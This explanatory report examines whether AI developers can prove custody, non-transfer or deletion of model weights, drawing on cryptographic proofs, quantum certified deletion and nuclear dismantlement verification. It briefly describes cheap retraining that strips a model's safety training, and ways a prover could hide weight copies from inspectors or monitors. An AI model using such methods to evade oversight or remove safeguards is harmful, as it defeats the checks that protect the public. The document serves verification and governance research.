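# Proving custody, non-transfer and deletion of AI model weights

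## Model weights and the three claims to be proved

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine what the model does. A developer sets them by training and stores them in a file, which can be copied as easily as any other. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so if someone takes a copy, the owner will not find anything missing. This is a problem when somebody else needs assurance that the developer still controls every copy, that no copy has gone to anyone else, or that no copy exists any more. Regulators already ask for such assurance and usually get a signed statement. Whether stronger evidence is possible depends on exactly what the developer claims and whom the other side has reason to distrust.

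### What weights are and how training produces them

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. Before training, the weights and the output are random.

Training repeats the same loop very many times. The network receives an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and makes a prediction. A formula turns the error into a single number, the loss L. An algorithm then calculates how much a small change in each weight w would raise or lower the loss (the derivative ∂L/∂w). It moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. According to the *International AI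 Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Shorter rounds of training on narrower data follow.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point. The chips running the training also hold copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that ordinary training therefore leaves many copies of a model on many separate chips. The finished model may never have existed as one file in one place.

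Once the developer puts the model into use, the weights usually stay fixed, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes. Inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, reads the weights without changing them.

If each weight (also called a parameter) is stored in one byte, a model with one trillion weights takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. Barnett gives about the same figure for the top openly published models, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a terabyte-sized file.

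### What a holder of the file can do

Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It found that someone with the weights needs only two more things to use a model without restriction. The first is the architecture, or layout of the network, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The second is computing power for inference (running the model), which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Barnett says a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few.

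The holder can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and add filters and monitoring around them. The filters are separate software, so a holder can leave them out. The refusals are in the weights, but further training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the older evidence, including work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A holder may also be able to change a model without training it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines a report in which Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit the weights of a small open model. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

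Developers can make tampering harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model whose training data had been filtered to remove text about biological hazards resisted later training in that subject more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after the main training. The Consensus still advises judging the risk of published weights on the assumption that someone will retrain them maliciously. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, by retraining or otherwise, and no part of its file has to match the original.

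### Custody, non-transfer and deletion

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) calls the party that tries to show its compliance the prover, and the party that judges the evidence the verifier. A prover might make any of three claims about model weights.

- Custody: every copy of the weights is accounted for and under known control.
- Non-transfer: no copy has left that control, by theft, leak, sale or gift.
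- Deletion: no usable copy remains anywhere.

Custody and deletion are claims about a single moment. Let C be the set of all copies that exist at that moment, and D the prover's list of copies. Custody requires every copy in C to appear in D and to be in a place under known control. Deletion requires C to be empty. An inspector can visit every entry in D and find it correct without learning whether C contains copies missing from D, which is the main reason it is hard to prove that no other copies exist.

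A claim of non-transfer covers a period of time, and it means little until the parties name a starting date and a boundary. In the cases below, the period starts with the first checkpoint and the boundary is the developer's own sites.

| Situation | Custody | Non-transfer | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model on its own site and lists every copy | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The developer sends a copy to a licensed host and lists that copy too | Holds | Fails | Fails |
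| A forgotten checkpoint sits on a disk in the developer's own storeroom | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| A thief copies the file unnoticed, and the developer later wipes every copy it has | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The developer and its licensed host wipe all their copies, and nobody else had one | Holds, with nothing left to account for | Fails | Holds |

If a model's weights have been stolen, the developer can wipe its disks and truthfully swear that it has destroyed every copy it held, even though a usable copy still exists. People use the word "deletion" for both "we deleted our copies" and "no copy remains", but the second is a wider claim. To prove it, the developer must also show that no copy survives outside its control, and the obvious way to do that is to prove non-transfer back to the first checkpoint. Monitoring that begins after training may therefore begin too late because, as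 Barnett observes, the weights may already have left the developer's control.

### Who would ask for proof

States that sign a treaty on AI are the most demanding case. Suppose two governments agree to destroy a model that both consider too dangerous. Each has to believe that the other has kept no copy, even though both have a strong incentive to keep one. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and says it could be infeasible to convince other states that all copies are gone even when they are. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about AI treaties in general, and expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. The two positions are compatible because Harack and colleagues emphasise controlling which models get made, and if a model is never trained, there are no copies to find.

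Regulators have the most practice with deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, lists seven such orders between 2019 and 2024 but reports that the remedy has barely appeared in court litigation. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, shows what counts as proof. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric data, and then had to confirm the destruction in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also request records and interview willing staff. Those terms discourage lying, but they don't address copies the company has forgotten or never knew it had lost. The order also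 let Everalbum keep material that another law or court required it to retain, so full compliance would not have guaranteed that the models were gone.

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) describes a more recent case in which such assurances were incomplete. In April 2026, the facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid. (The FTC had settled with OkCupid, and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.) Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. The first of these assurances is a deletion claim about the models, and the second is a non-transfer claim about the data. As Reuters reports them, neither covers whether anyone else received a copy of the models. Clarifai did not respond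 when asked how many models there had been.

Export-control offices have so far dealt more with access to models than with weight files. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of that order unprecedented. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30. Its letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. Anthropic could comply within hours because it ran the models itself. An office that licensed the export of a weight file could not shut the model off, and would need evidence that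 the recipient had not passed the file on.

A private contract can raise the same question. A hospital or a bank may want to run a licensed model on its own machines so that its data stays on site. The customer is then the prover and the developer is the verifier. The developer wants to know that the customer has made no extra copies and, when the licence ends, that it has deleted the copies it had. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for trained models, counts both weights shared with a known partner and weights published openly as releases that nobody can withdraw.

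### The thief and the developer

Much of the existing work on protecting weights aims to prevent theft by a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service, or an employee recruited by one of them. For RAND's study, for example, researchers interviewed 32 experts, compiled the known ways of stealing weights, and set out five levels of security, and they addressed their advice to AI companies. This work assumes that the developer wants to stop the weights from getting out.

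A verifier has to allow for the possibility that the developer wants to keep a secret copy, or that its government might order it to hand one over and stay silent. Harack and colleagues describe a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rules only when it thinks it can avoid being caught. A developer acting this way can get around security measures much more easily than an outside thief. Suppose it encrypts its 1-terabyte weights file, logs every access to it, and blocks large uploads from the building. A thief has to defeat all of those measures. The developer's own staff hold the key, administer the log and write the rule that blocks uploads, and they can change any of these on a manager's instruction. Requiring two people to approve each access stops one employee acting alone, but not two who are both following orders. Barnett makes the same point about secure chips, from which a developer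 could extract weights far more easily than an outsider could.

A tool that protects weights from thieves helps a verifier only if the prover cannot secretly disable it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a few sites, and acknowledges that another party would need to be able to verify the security there, including its resistance to insiders. Securing the sites would be hard even without verification, since the paper, drawing on RAND, warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

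The two concerns can also conflict. An inspector with enough access to check the developer's claim may also have enough to learn the developer's secrets or steal the weights. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it gives even an honest prover a reason to limit inspectors' access.

### Hashes, keys and attestation

Nearly every technical proposal for proving something about weights uses one of three tools.

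A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size, including the 1-terabyte example, into 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file completely changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash or to rebuild a file from its hash. A prover can therefore publish the hash of a model today and show later that a given file is that model. *Missing-by-Design* (2026), a method for removing one type of input data from a model's parameters, includes a SHA-256 hash of the altered parameters in its deletion certificate for this purpose. The hash identifies the new file but does not show how many copies of the old one exist. *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets a verifier check that a device's predictions come from the approved, altered weights, but explicitly leaves the physical deletion of the earlier weights out of scope.

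An encryption key is a short secret number, often 32 bytes long, used to scramble a file and restore it. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so a prover could in principle guard or destroy the key and worry less about copies of the encrypted file. But a key is even easier to copy than a terabyte of weights, and the chips have to work on decrypted weights whenever the model runs.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which code and data it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. At start-up, the chip computes hashes of what it loads and signs them. A verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. This can give the verifier evidence about a machine it has never seen, if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the chip open to extract the key. The evidence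 covers only that chip, and a second copy of the weights on an ordinary disk would produce no attestation.

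## Why the absence of a copy is hard to prove

The argument that a verifier cannot rule out an undeclared copy of the weights rests on four premises.

1. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged.
2. Copying need not leave a trace anywhere else.
3. "No other copy exists" is a claim about every storage device the prover could have reached.
4. The verifier can inspect only some of those devices.

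If all four premises hold, the verifier may see the same things whether or not the prover has hidden a copy, so it cannot tell whether one exists. But the premises are not equally certain, and better technology or a well-designed agreement could weaken some of them.

### Testing the premises

Copying data leaves the original unchanged. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) notes that nothing can stop an untrusted device that has a string of bits from making any number of copies. Encryption doesn't help much, since the device can copy the encrypted file and decrypt it if the key later leaks. Changing this would require storing the data in something other than ordinary bits.

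Whether copying leaves a trace elsewhere is less clear. Goyal and Raizes (2025), in *Proofs of No Intrusion*, argue that nobody can reliably detect the theft of ordinary data because "a perfect copy leaves no evidence". That is true of the file itself, but the computer around it may keep records. Grier (2011), in *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, found that copying a single file on Windows XP did not even update the time at which the system said someone had last opened it. Copying a large folder was different, because the computer had to open every subfolder in turn and stamped them all with nearly the same time. Normal use later moves some of those stamps forward but never back, and people rarely open most of their folders, so a cluster of identical stamps with nothing older can survive for months. In a simulation, Grier copied a folder of 1,000 items on day 200 and could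 still see the cluster on day 300. In a real investigation, the method supported a suspicion that someone had copied a folder about 50 days earlier. (It also flagged a second folder, which turned out to be an authorised copy.)

This method is unlikely to work for model weights because it needs many subfolders, and weights usually sit in a few very large files. It also assumes that nobody has reset the clock or switched off the time stamps, which a developer under inspection could do because it runs its own machines. A log that the developer could not alter would be much better evidence. But Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training could miss weights extracted through a side channel, by working out what a chip is processing from physical effects such as its power use.

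In principle, a verifier can prove that no copy exists by checking every place one could be. But that requires a complete list of places, and the verifier has to trust that nothing is missing from it. An agreement could shorten the list by confining the weights to a few sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, provided the confinement starts when training does.

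More inspectors with wider access would only partly weaken the last premise, because no government will open every intelligence facility to a rival and inspectors cannot search every private home.

### The unequal burden of proof

Harack and colleagues describe this difficulty as a general problem with negative claims. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, just as the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one, but no single demonstration shows that a state lacks a capability. Inspecting records doesn't solve the problem, because a prover can open its whole information system to inspectors and still be running another one in secret.

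Inspectors cope with this by starting from the prover's declaration, because they can check specific statements about specific objects, and by separately looking for signs that it leaves something out. Some inputs are also finite, which helps. If a country has a known number of AI chips and can account for what most of them were doing, only the rest could have been used for secret training.

That last technique is the most powerful, but it mostly fails for copies of a file. An hour of computing used for one job is not available for another, and a kilogram of plutonium in one warhead cannot also be in a second. But copying the weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors have no fixed total to check the copies against. Harack and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that data has not been copied.

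### Proving that a file still exists

Possession is much easier to prove than absence. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) developed the proof of retrievability for customers who store large files with an outside archive and want to confirm that the archive still has them.

1. Before handing over the file F, the verifier picks a random secret key k and computes a fingerprint r = h(k, F), which depends on the key and on every bit of the file. The verifier keeps k and r and can discard F.
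2. Some time later, the verifier reveals k as a challenge.
3. The archive computes h(k, F) and sends back the result, which might be 32 bytes long. The verifier checks that it equals r.

The archive could not have prepared the answer in advance because it did not know k. To answer correctly, it must still have the file or be able to get it from somebody who does.

Each key works only once, though, and the archive has to read the entire file every time. Juels and Kaliski therefore proposed a less demanding version in which the verifier encrypts the file and hides random check blocks inside it. The archive can't tell these blocks from the rest. The verifier later asks for a sample of the check blocks by position. If the archive has corrupted 20% of the file, each request has about a one in five chance of exposing the damage, and the probability that 100 requests all miss it is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about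 2 in 10 billion. The stored file contains enough redundancy to repair losses too small for sampling to catch. The redundancy and check blocks typically make the file about 15% larger.

A 2026 proposal would apply this to AI developers that promise to keep their old models. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders have no way to check. Under the proposal, a developer would register a fingerprint when it archives a model, and then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the matching file, without having to send the file to anyone. Storage would cost roughly $10,000 over thirty years. An auditor would still need to examine the file at the start, since a developer could otherwise register and store a file full of zeros instead of the model.

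Passing the test shows that at least one copy exists, but not how many, because a developer with a thousand copies would give the same answer as a developer with one.

### Why there is no proof of non-possession

Proving deletion in the same way would require a challenge that only someone *without* the file could answer. No such challenge exists for ordinary data, because anyone who has the file can act as though they don't.

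An honest developer that has deleted its weights will follow some procedure to answer the verifier's questions. A dishonest developer can keep a copy on a disconnected disk and follow the same procedure. The verifier then receives the same answers with the same probabilities, so both developers pass any test equally often. *Proving Erasure* (2019) similarly concludes that a storage company told to erase a customer's data cannot prove that it kept no secret backup. Failing a proof of retrievability would not prove deletion either, because a developer that still has the weights can give wrong answers on purpose.

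The argument assumes that the hidden copy uses no resource the verifier is measuring. A verifier can make a machine fill its whole memory with fresh random data, which leaves no room for the weights on that machine, but this doesn't affect a copy on a disk in a drawer.

### The quantum exception

Quantum physics makes the first premise false for some kinds of data. A photon can carry a bit in either of two ways, which physicists call bases. A recipient who measures the photon in the sender's basis gets the bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit. The recipient also has no general way to copy a photon in an unknown state and measure one copy in each basis.

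In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) used this to design an encrypted message whose recipient can prove that it has given up any chance of reading it. They compare it to returning a locked safe that you never had the key to, so getting the key later doesn't help you. Apart from error correction, the scheme has four steps.

1. The sender prepares a long row of photons, each carrying a random bit in a randomly chosen basis, A or B. The A bits will scramble the message and the B bits will serve as checks.
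2. The sender transmits the photons and the scrambled message, but keeps the list of bases secret.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in basis B and reports the results. This destroys the A bits.
4. The sender compares the reported B bits with its own record. If they match, it accepts the deletion.

A cheating recipient would measure the A photons in basis A and keep the results, but it doesn't know which photons those are. Each time it wrongly measures a check photon in basis A, it has a 50% chance of reporting the right bit. If it does this to 20 check photons, it gets them all right about once in a million attempts. Broadbent and Islam's proof also covers cleverer strategies. It relies on an uncertainty relation, H_min(X|E) + H_max(Z|Z′) ≥ n for n photons. The first term is a cheater's uncertainty about the bits in basis A, and the second is the uncertainty about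 the bits in basis B that remains after the recipient reports its measurements. The two terms can't both be small, so a recipient that can report the check bits accurately must know little about the message.

Cryptographers have since extended the idea. Goyal and Raizes designed a test that lets a quantum server show that nobody has stolen usable data from it. The test doesn't destroy the data, and it is close to a proof of non-transfer. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes how a customer with only ordinary equipment can upload data, check it for theft and verify its deletion, although the server still needs to store quantum states. Earlier schemes that met the usual security standard needed many quantum bits for each bit of the message. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that needs little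 more than one quantum bit per message bit for long messages.

The hardware is much further behind. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first experiment, in which about 1,000 photons per second got through the equipment and each message photon carried 0.84 bits of the message. At that rate, sending a 1-terabyte file would take about 300 years. A sender could avoid this delay by encrypting the weights in the ordinary way and sending only the 32-byte key as photons, which would take seconds. But the recipient would then have to store those photons until it was time to read or delete them, and the experiment had no quantum memory that could do so.

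The main problem is that somebody has already read the weights, and better hardware would not change that. Broadbent and Islam's guarantee holds only if the recipient does not get the key until after it has deleted the message. A recipient that already had the key could read the message without disturbing the photons and still produce a valid certificate. Anyone who runs a model in the normal way needs the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where they can be copied like any other data. A developer is in an even worse position to prove deletion, because it computed the weights on its own chips rather than receiving them from somebody else. It could encode a copy in photons and certify the destruction of that copy, but a verifier would learn nothing about the originals.

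Chung and colleagues' methods might help when a customer licenses a model. They cover software leasing and encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it, so a hospital could in principle run a model without ever seeing its weights and later prove that it had given the model up. The hospital would need a quantum computer able to run the model, and none exists for anything the size of a current frontier model. The developer would also still have its own copy.

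### Barnett's judgement

Barnett wrote in August 2026 that verifiable deletion is unsolved, for mostly practical reasons: training creates many copies, there are side channels, the developer has easy access to its own hardware, and a copy may have left before monitoring began.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper argues that governments should prevent the most dangerous models from being trained at all. That conclusion is easier to defend if deletion can't be verified, but the paper's reasons for doubting verification are sound on their own, though some are stronger than others. Careful records could account for a large number of checkpoints, and better-shielded chips might close some side channels. However, no later measurement of the developer's machines will show that a copy didn't leave them before monitoring began. Barnett's fallback is to monitor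 what the developer runs on its chips and keep watching for weights leaving, while accepting that even this may not be enough.

### Is confidence enough?

One could object that this standard of proof is too strict, since verification has never provided certainty and states sign treaties anyway. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Perhaps a verifier only needs to search enough places to be reasonably confident that no copy exists.

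The objection is right about the standard, but a partial search provides less confidence than one might expect. Suppose the verifier initially believes there is a 50% chance that the prover has hidden one copy. A hidden copy would be equally likely to be in any of the possible hiding places, and inspectors would always recognise it if they looked in the right one. If they search a fraction f of the places and find nothing, Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hidden copy from p (here 0.5) to p(1 − f)/(1 − pf).

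| Share of hiding places searched | Probability of a hidden copy after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

To get below 5%, the inspectors would have to search about 95% of the places where a copy could be. Searching every declared data centre might cover well under 1%, if those places include disks in offices, homes and foreign countries.

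The example also overstates how much inspectors can learn, because it assumes that the prover picks a hiding place at random. A prover who knows where inspectors are allowed to go will hide the copy somewhere else. If a hidden copy would never be at a declared site, the probability that one exists stays at 50% however many declared sites turn out to be clean.

How much doubt a verifier can tolerate depends on how much harm a violation would do. A state with thousands of nuclear weapons might not worry much about a rival hiding one more. But one hidden copy of a model's weights is as bad as a thousand, because whoever has it can make more.

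Other evidence can help a lot. If staff interviews have an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden copy and turn up nothing, the 47% in the table falls to 31%. Confining the weights to a few sites before training starts could help even more, because inspectors could then search them all. Their confidence would then depend on how sure they were that no copy had left those sites.

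## What nuclear dismantlement verification shows and where it stops applying

Arms-control inspectors have spent decades on a related problem. A state that agrees to give up nuclear warheads has to convince others that the objects it takes apart are real warheads, and that it has not kept any back. Inspectors cannot look inside a warhead, because its design is secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and showing inspectors how a warhead works could do that.

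A declaration is correct if every item on it is what the state says it is, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors have developed good ways to check correctness, even for secret objects. To check completeness, they have relied on the fact that plutonium and enriched uranium take years to make and can't be copied.

### Following a warhead through dismantlement

Suppose a state presents a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead. Inspectors attach a tag, which identifies the container, and a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it, and they check both whenever the container moves. This chain of custody can show that the object arriving at the dismantling plant is the one that left storage. It can't show that the object is a warhead, because the state could have put a dummy in the container before the inspectors sealed it.

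The inspectors therefore need to measure the object as well. They can test its attributes, which are general properties that any warhead of that kind should have. Or they can compare it with a template, which is a recorded measurement of a warhead they already believe is genuine. A state could pass an attribute test with any suitable lump of plutonium. A template comparison is harder to pass with a fake, but the recording is secret, and somebody has to establish that the original warhead was real.

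Both kinds of measurement pick up radiation that could reveal the design. To protect it, an information barrier encloses the detector and its computer in a box that displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, gives an example in which the plutonium passes if it contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. If the true ratio is sixteen, the box displays "pass" without showing the inspectors the ratio.

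Both sides then have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly records the full measurement, and the inspectors worry that it displays "pass" for everything. The host will not want a box built by the inspectors near a warhead, and the inspectors have little reason to believe one built by the host. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce confidence in future agreements.

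### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK-Norway exercises

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on these methods together from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, says the parties considered four increasingly ambitious options: accept only unclassified material, accept classified material without confirming that it came from a warhead, confirm that each object was a warhead of a particular model, or follow warheads from the moment they came off a missile. They chose to accept classified material of unconfirmed origin, so even this large official project did not try to show that an object was a real warhead.

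The chosen test checked three attributes: the presence of plutonium, the ratio of its isotopes, and a mass above a minimum set for each facility. Gamma rays identify the isotopes because each isotope emits them at its own set of energies. To estimate the mass, the equipment also counts neutrons that arrive almost together, since a splitting nucleus releases several at once.

After the test, sealed containers would go to a plant that converted the plutonium into a form that revealed no secrets. Inspectors would not watch the conversion. They would monitor everything crossing the plant's perimeter, measure the plutonium that came out, and enter once a year to check that no warhead parts had piled up inside and nobody had made an undeclared opening in the walls.

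By November 2001 the two states had nearly agreed on a model treaty text, but the new Bush and Putin governments had less interest in it. They closed the project in 2002 and called it a success. Its final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That finding was generous. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar at a Vienna research centre, reports that Shea listed the authentication of the equipment among the unresolved issues. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but neither state ever negotiated an agreement to use the system.

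Britain and Norway ran a smaller project, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In December 2008 the host and inspecting teams negotiated what the inspectors could see and toured the facilities. The inspection followed in Norway in June 2009, and the UK government (2010) reported on it to the NPT's members. The two countries also worked on an information barrier.

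The exercise covered the dismantlement of a single notional warhead, which Hoibraten says the partners considered the "easiest" task. It could test whether inspectors would believe that the host had dismantled the warhead it presented, but not whether they would believe that it had no others. Even the first question needed more work, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists three areas of research since the exercise: how to give inspectors limited access, how to build information barriers, and how much confidence the whole process can provide. The US Department of Energy (2017) also concluded, from American work with Britain, that verification depends on protecting secrets while giving inspectors enough information.

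### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding most of the trouble with information barriers by never recording the secret measurement. Their method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. It compares a test item with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each into an array of detectors.

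1. The host works out how many neutrons each detector would count behind a genuine warhead. It secretly preloads each detector with the difference between that number and an agreed total, such as 5,000. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where 1,800 neutrons would get through, the preload is 3,200.
2. The host presents two preloaded arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on which item.
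3. They expose both items to the same neutron beam and read the detectors.
4. If an item matches the preload, every detector reads about 5,000. The inspector sees a uniform picture with no trace of the warhead's shape.

If the host has removed some material from the test item, more neutrons get through. The detector that should have counted 1,800 might count 2,300, making its total 5,500 instead of 5,000. Chance normally changes a total of 5,000 by about 71 (its square root), so a difference of 500 would be obvious.

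The host could try to cheat by preloading one array to match a fake item. But it can't know which array the inspector will use on the fake, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the cheating. After n rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3% after five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presented the idea in *Nature*, with calculations showing that the method could detect diverted material. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated it on real objects. The detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed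 another method, which scrambles the measurement physically instead of with software.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the protocol as template matching. Two identical dummies would still pass, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is real. Picking the reference at random from a deployed missile would help, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The host also has to preload the detectors accurately, since a mistake would leave part of the design visible in the picture.

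### Accounting for nuclear material

None of these methods would find a warhead that the state left off its list. For that, inspectors turn to material accountancy, which works like checking a bank statement. They draw a boundary around a plant or programme and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (B + A) − (R + E)

Here B is the amount present at the beginning, A is the amount that came in, R is the amount that went out and E is the amount present at the end. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives estimates for South Africa's programme, which made nuclear weapons from highly enriched uranium.

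| Entry | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|
| Present at the beginning (B) | 0 kg |
| Received by the weapons programme (A) | 478 kg |
| Scrap removed and recycled (R) | 88 kg |
| In seven weapon cores at the end (E) | 385 kg |
| Unaccounted for (MUF) | 5 kg |

Albright puts the losses at about 6 kg, and the difference is due to rounding. To judge whether a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The 5 kg in the table contains only about 4.4 kg of uranium-235.

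Measurement errors limit what the method can detect. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The material balance is still useful because material is conserved. A state that hides 50 kg of uranium must either leave a gap in its accounts or falsify them, and the false entries must match the records of a large plant that ran for years.

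### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. After President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme, engineers removed the uranium, melted it down and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 and in October gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list did not mention the former weapons programme, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out, and the treaty did not require it to.

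IAEA members asked for a check that South Africa's list was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) treats this separately from correctness, which inspectors tested by measuring the declared uranium. To check completeness, a special team tried to reconstruct everything the country's pilot enrichment plant had produced since 1974. It compared the plant's accounts with operating logs, records of which sections had been running, and electricity use since 1980. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep these records for only five years, so the team was lucky to have them.

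An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with less. The total amount of uranium-235 stays the same, so anything missing from the tails must have gone into the product or been lost. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) did this calculation from outside the programme. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and the plant's 370,643 kg of tails averaged 0.456%. Each kilogram of tails was therefore missing about 2.55 grams of uranium-235, or 945 kg in total. After allowing for the plant's start-up and for reactor fuel, Cochran estimated that about 758 kg had gone into highly enriched uranium that could have been used in weapons.

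The plant's managers had never measured the tails carefully, because they were worth so little. South African officials put the uncertainty in the average concentration at 0.071 percentage points. Across all the tails, that comes to 263 kg of uranium-235, or 526 kg at the two standard deviations that statisticians often use. The officials said that the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of the larger figure. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg was unaccounted for, enough for about two more bombs. It might have been in the tails all along, or the government might have hidden it.

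To investigate the discrepancy, the IAEA team made four more visits, examined thousands of records, and studied chemical losses specific to the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium figures were consistent. Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, says the checking took 21 months.

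### What doubt remained

In 1992, while they were still checking the list, inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found a corrugated-metal building on a concrete floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence that the site had been used to test nuclear explosives. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test there, but it had drilled two shafts for that purpose and, according to Stumpf, put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of them in 1987. This was apparently the building the inspectors had visited, without knowing that it covered a test shaft. De Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, and IAEA inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete that July.

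De Klerk's announcement gave inspectors a much better account to check. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, recalls exceptional access to people and sites. Kelley was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the weapon designs. South Africa ruled out questions about foreign suppliers and about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons, but let inspectors visit nearly anywhere they asked.

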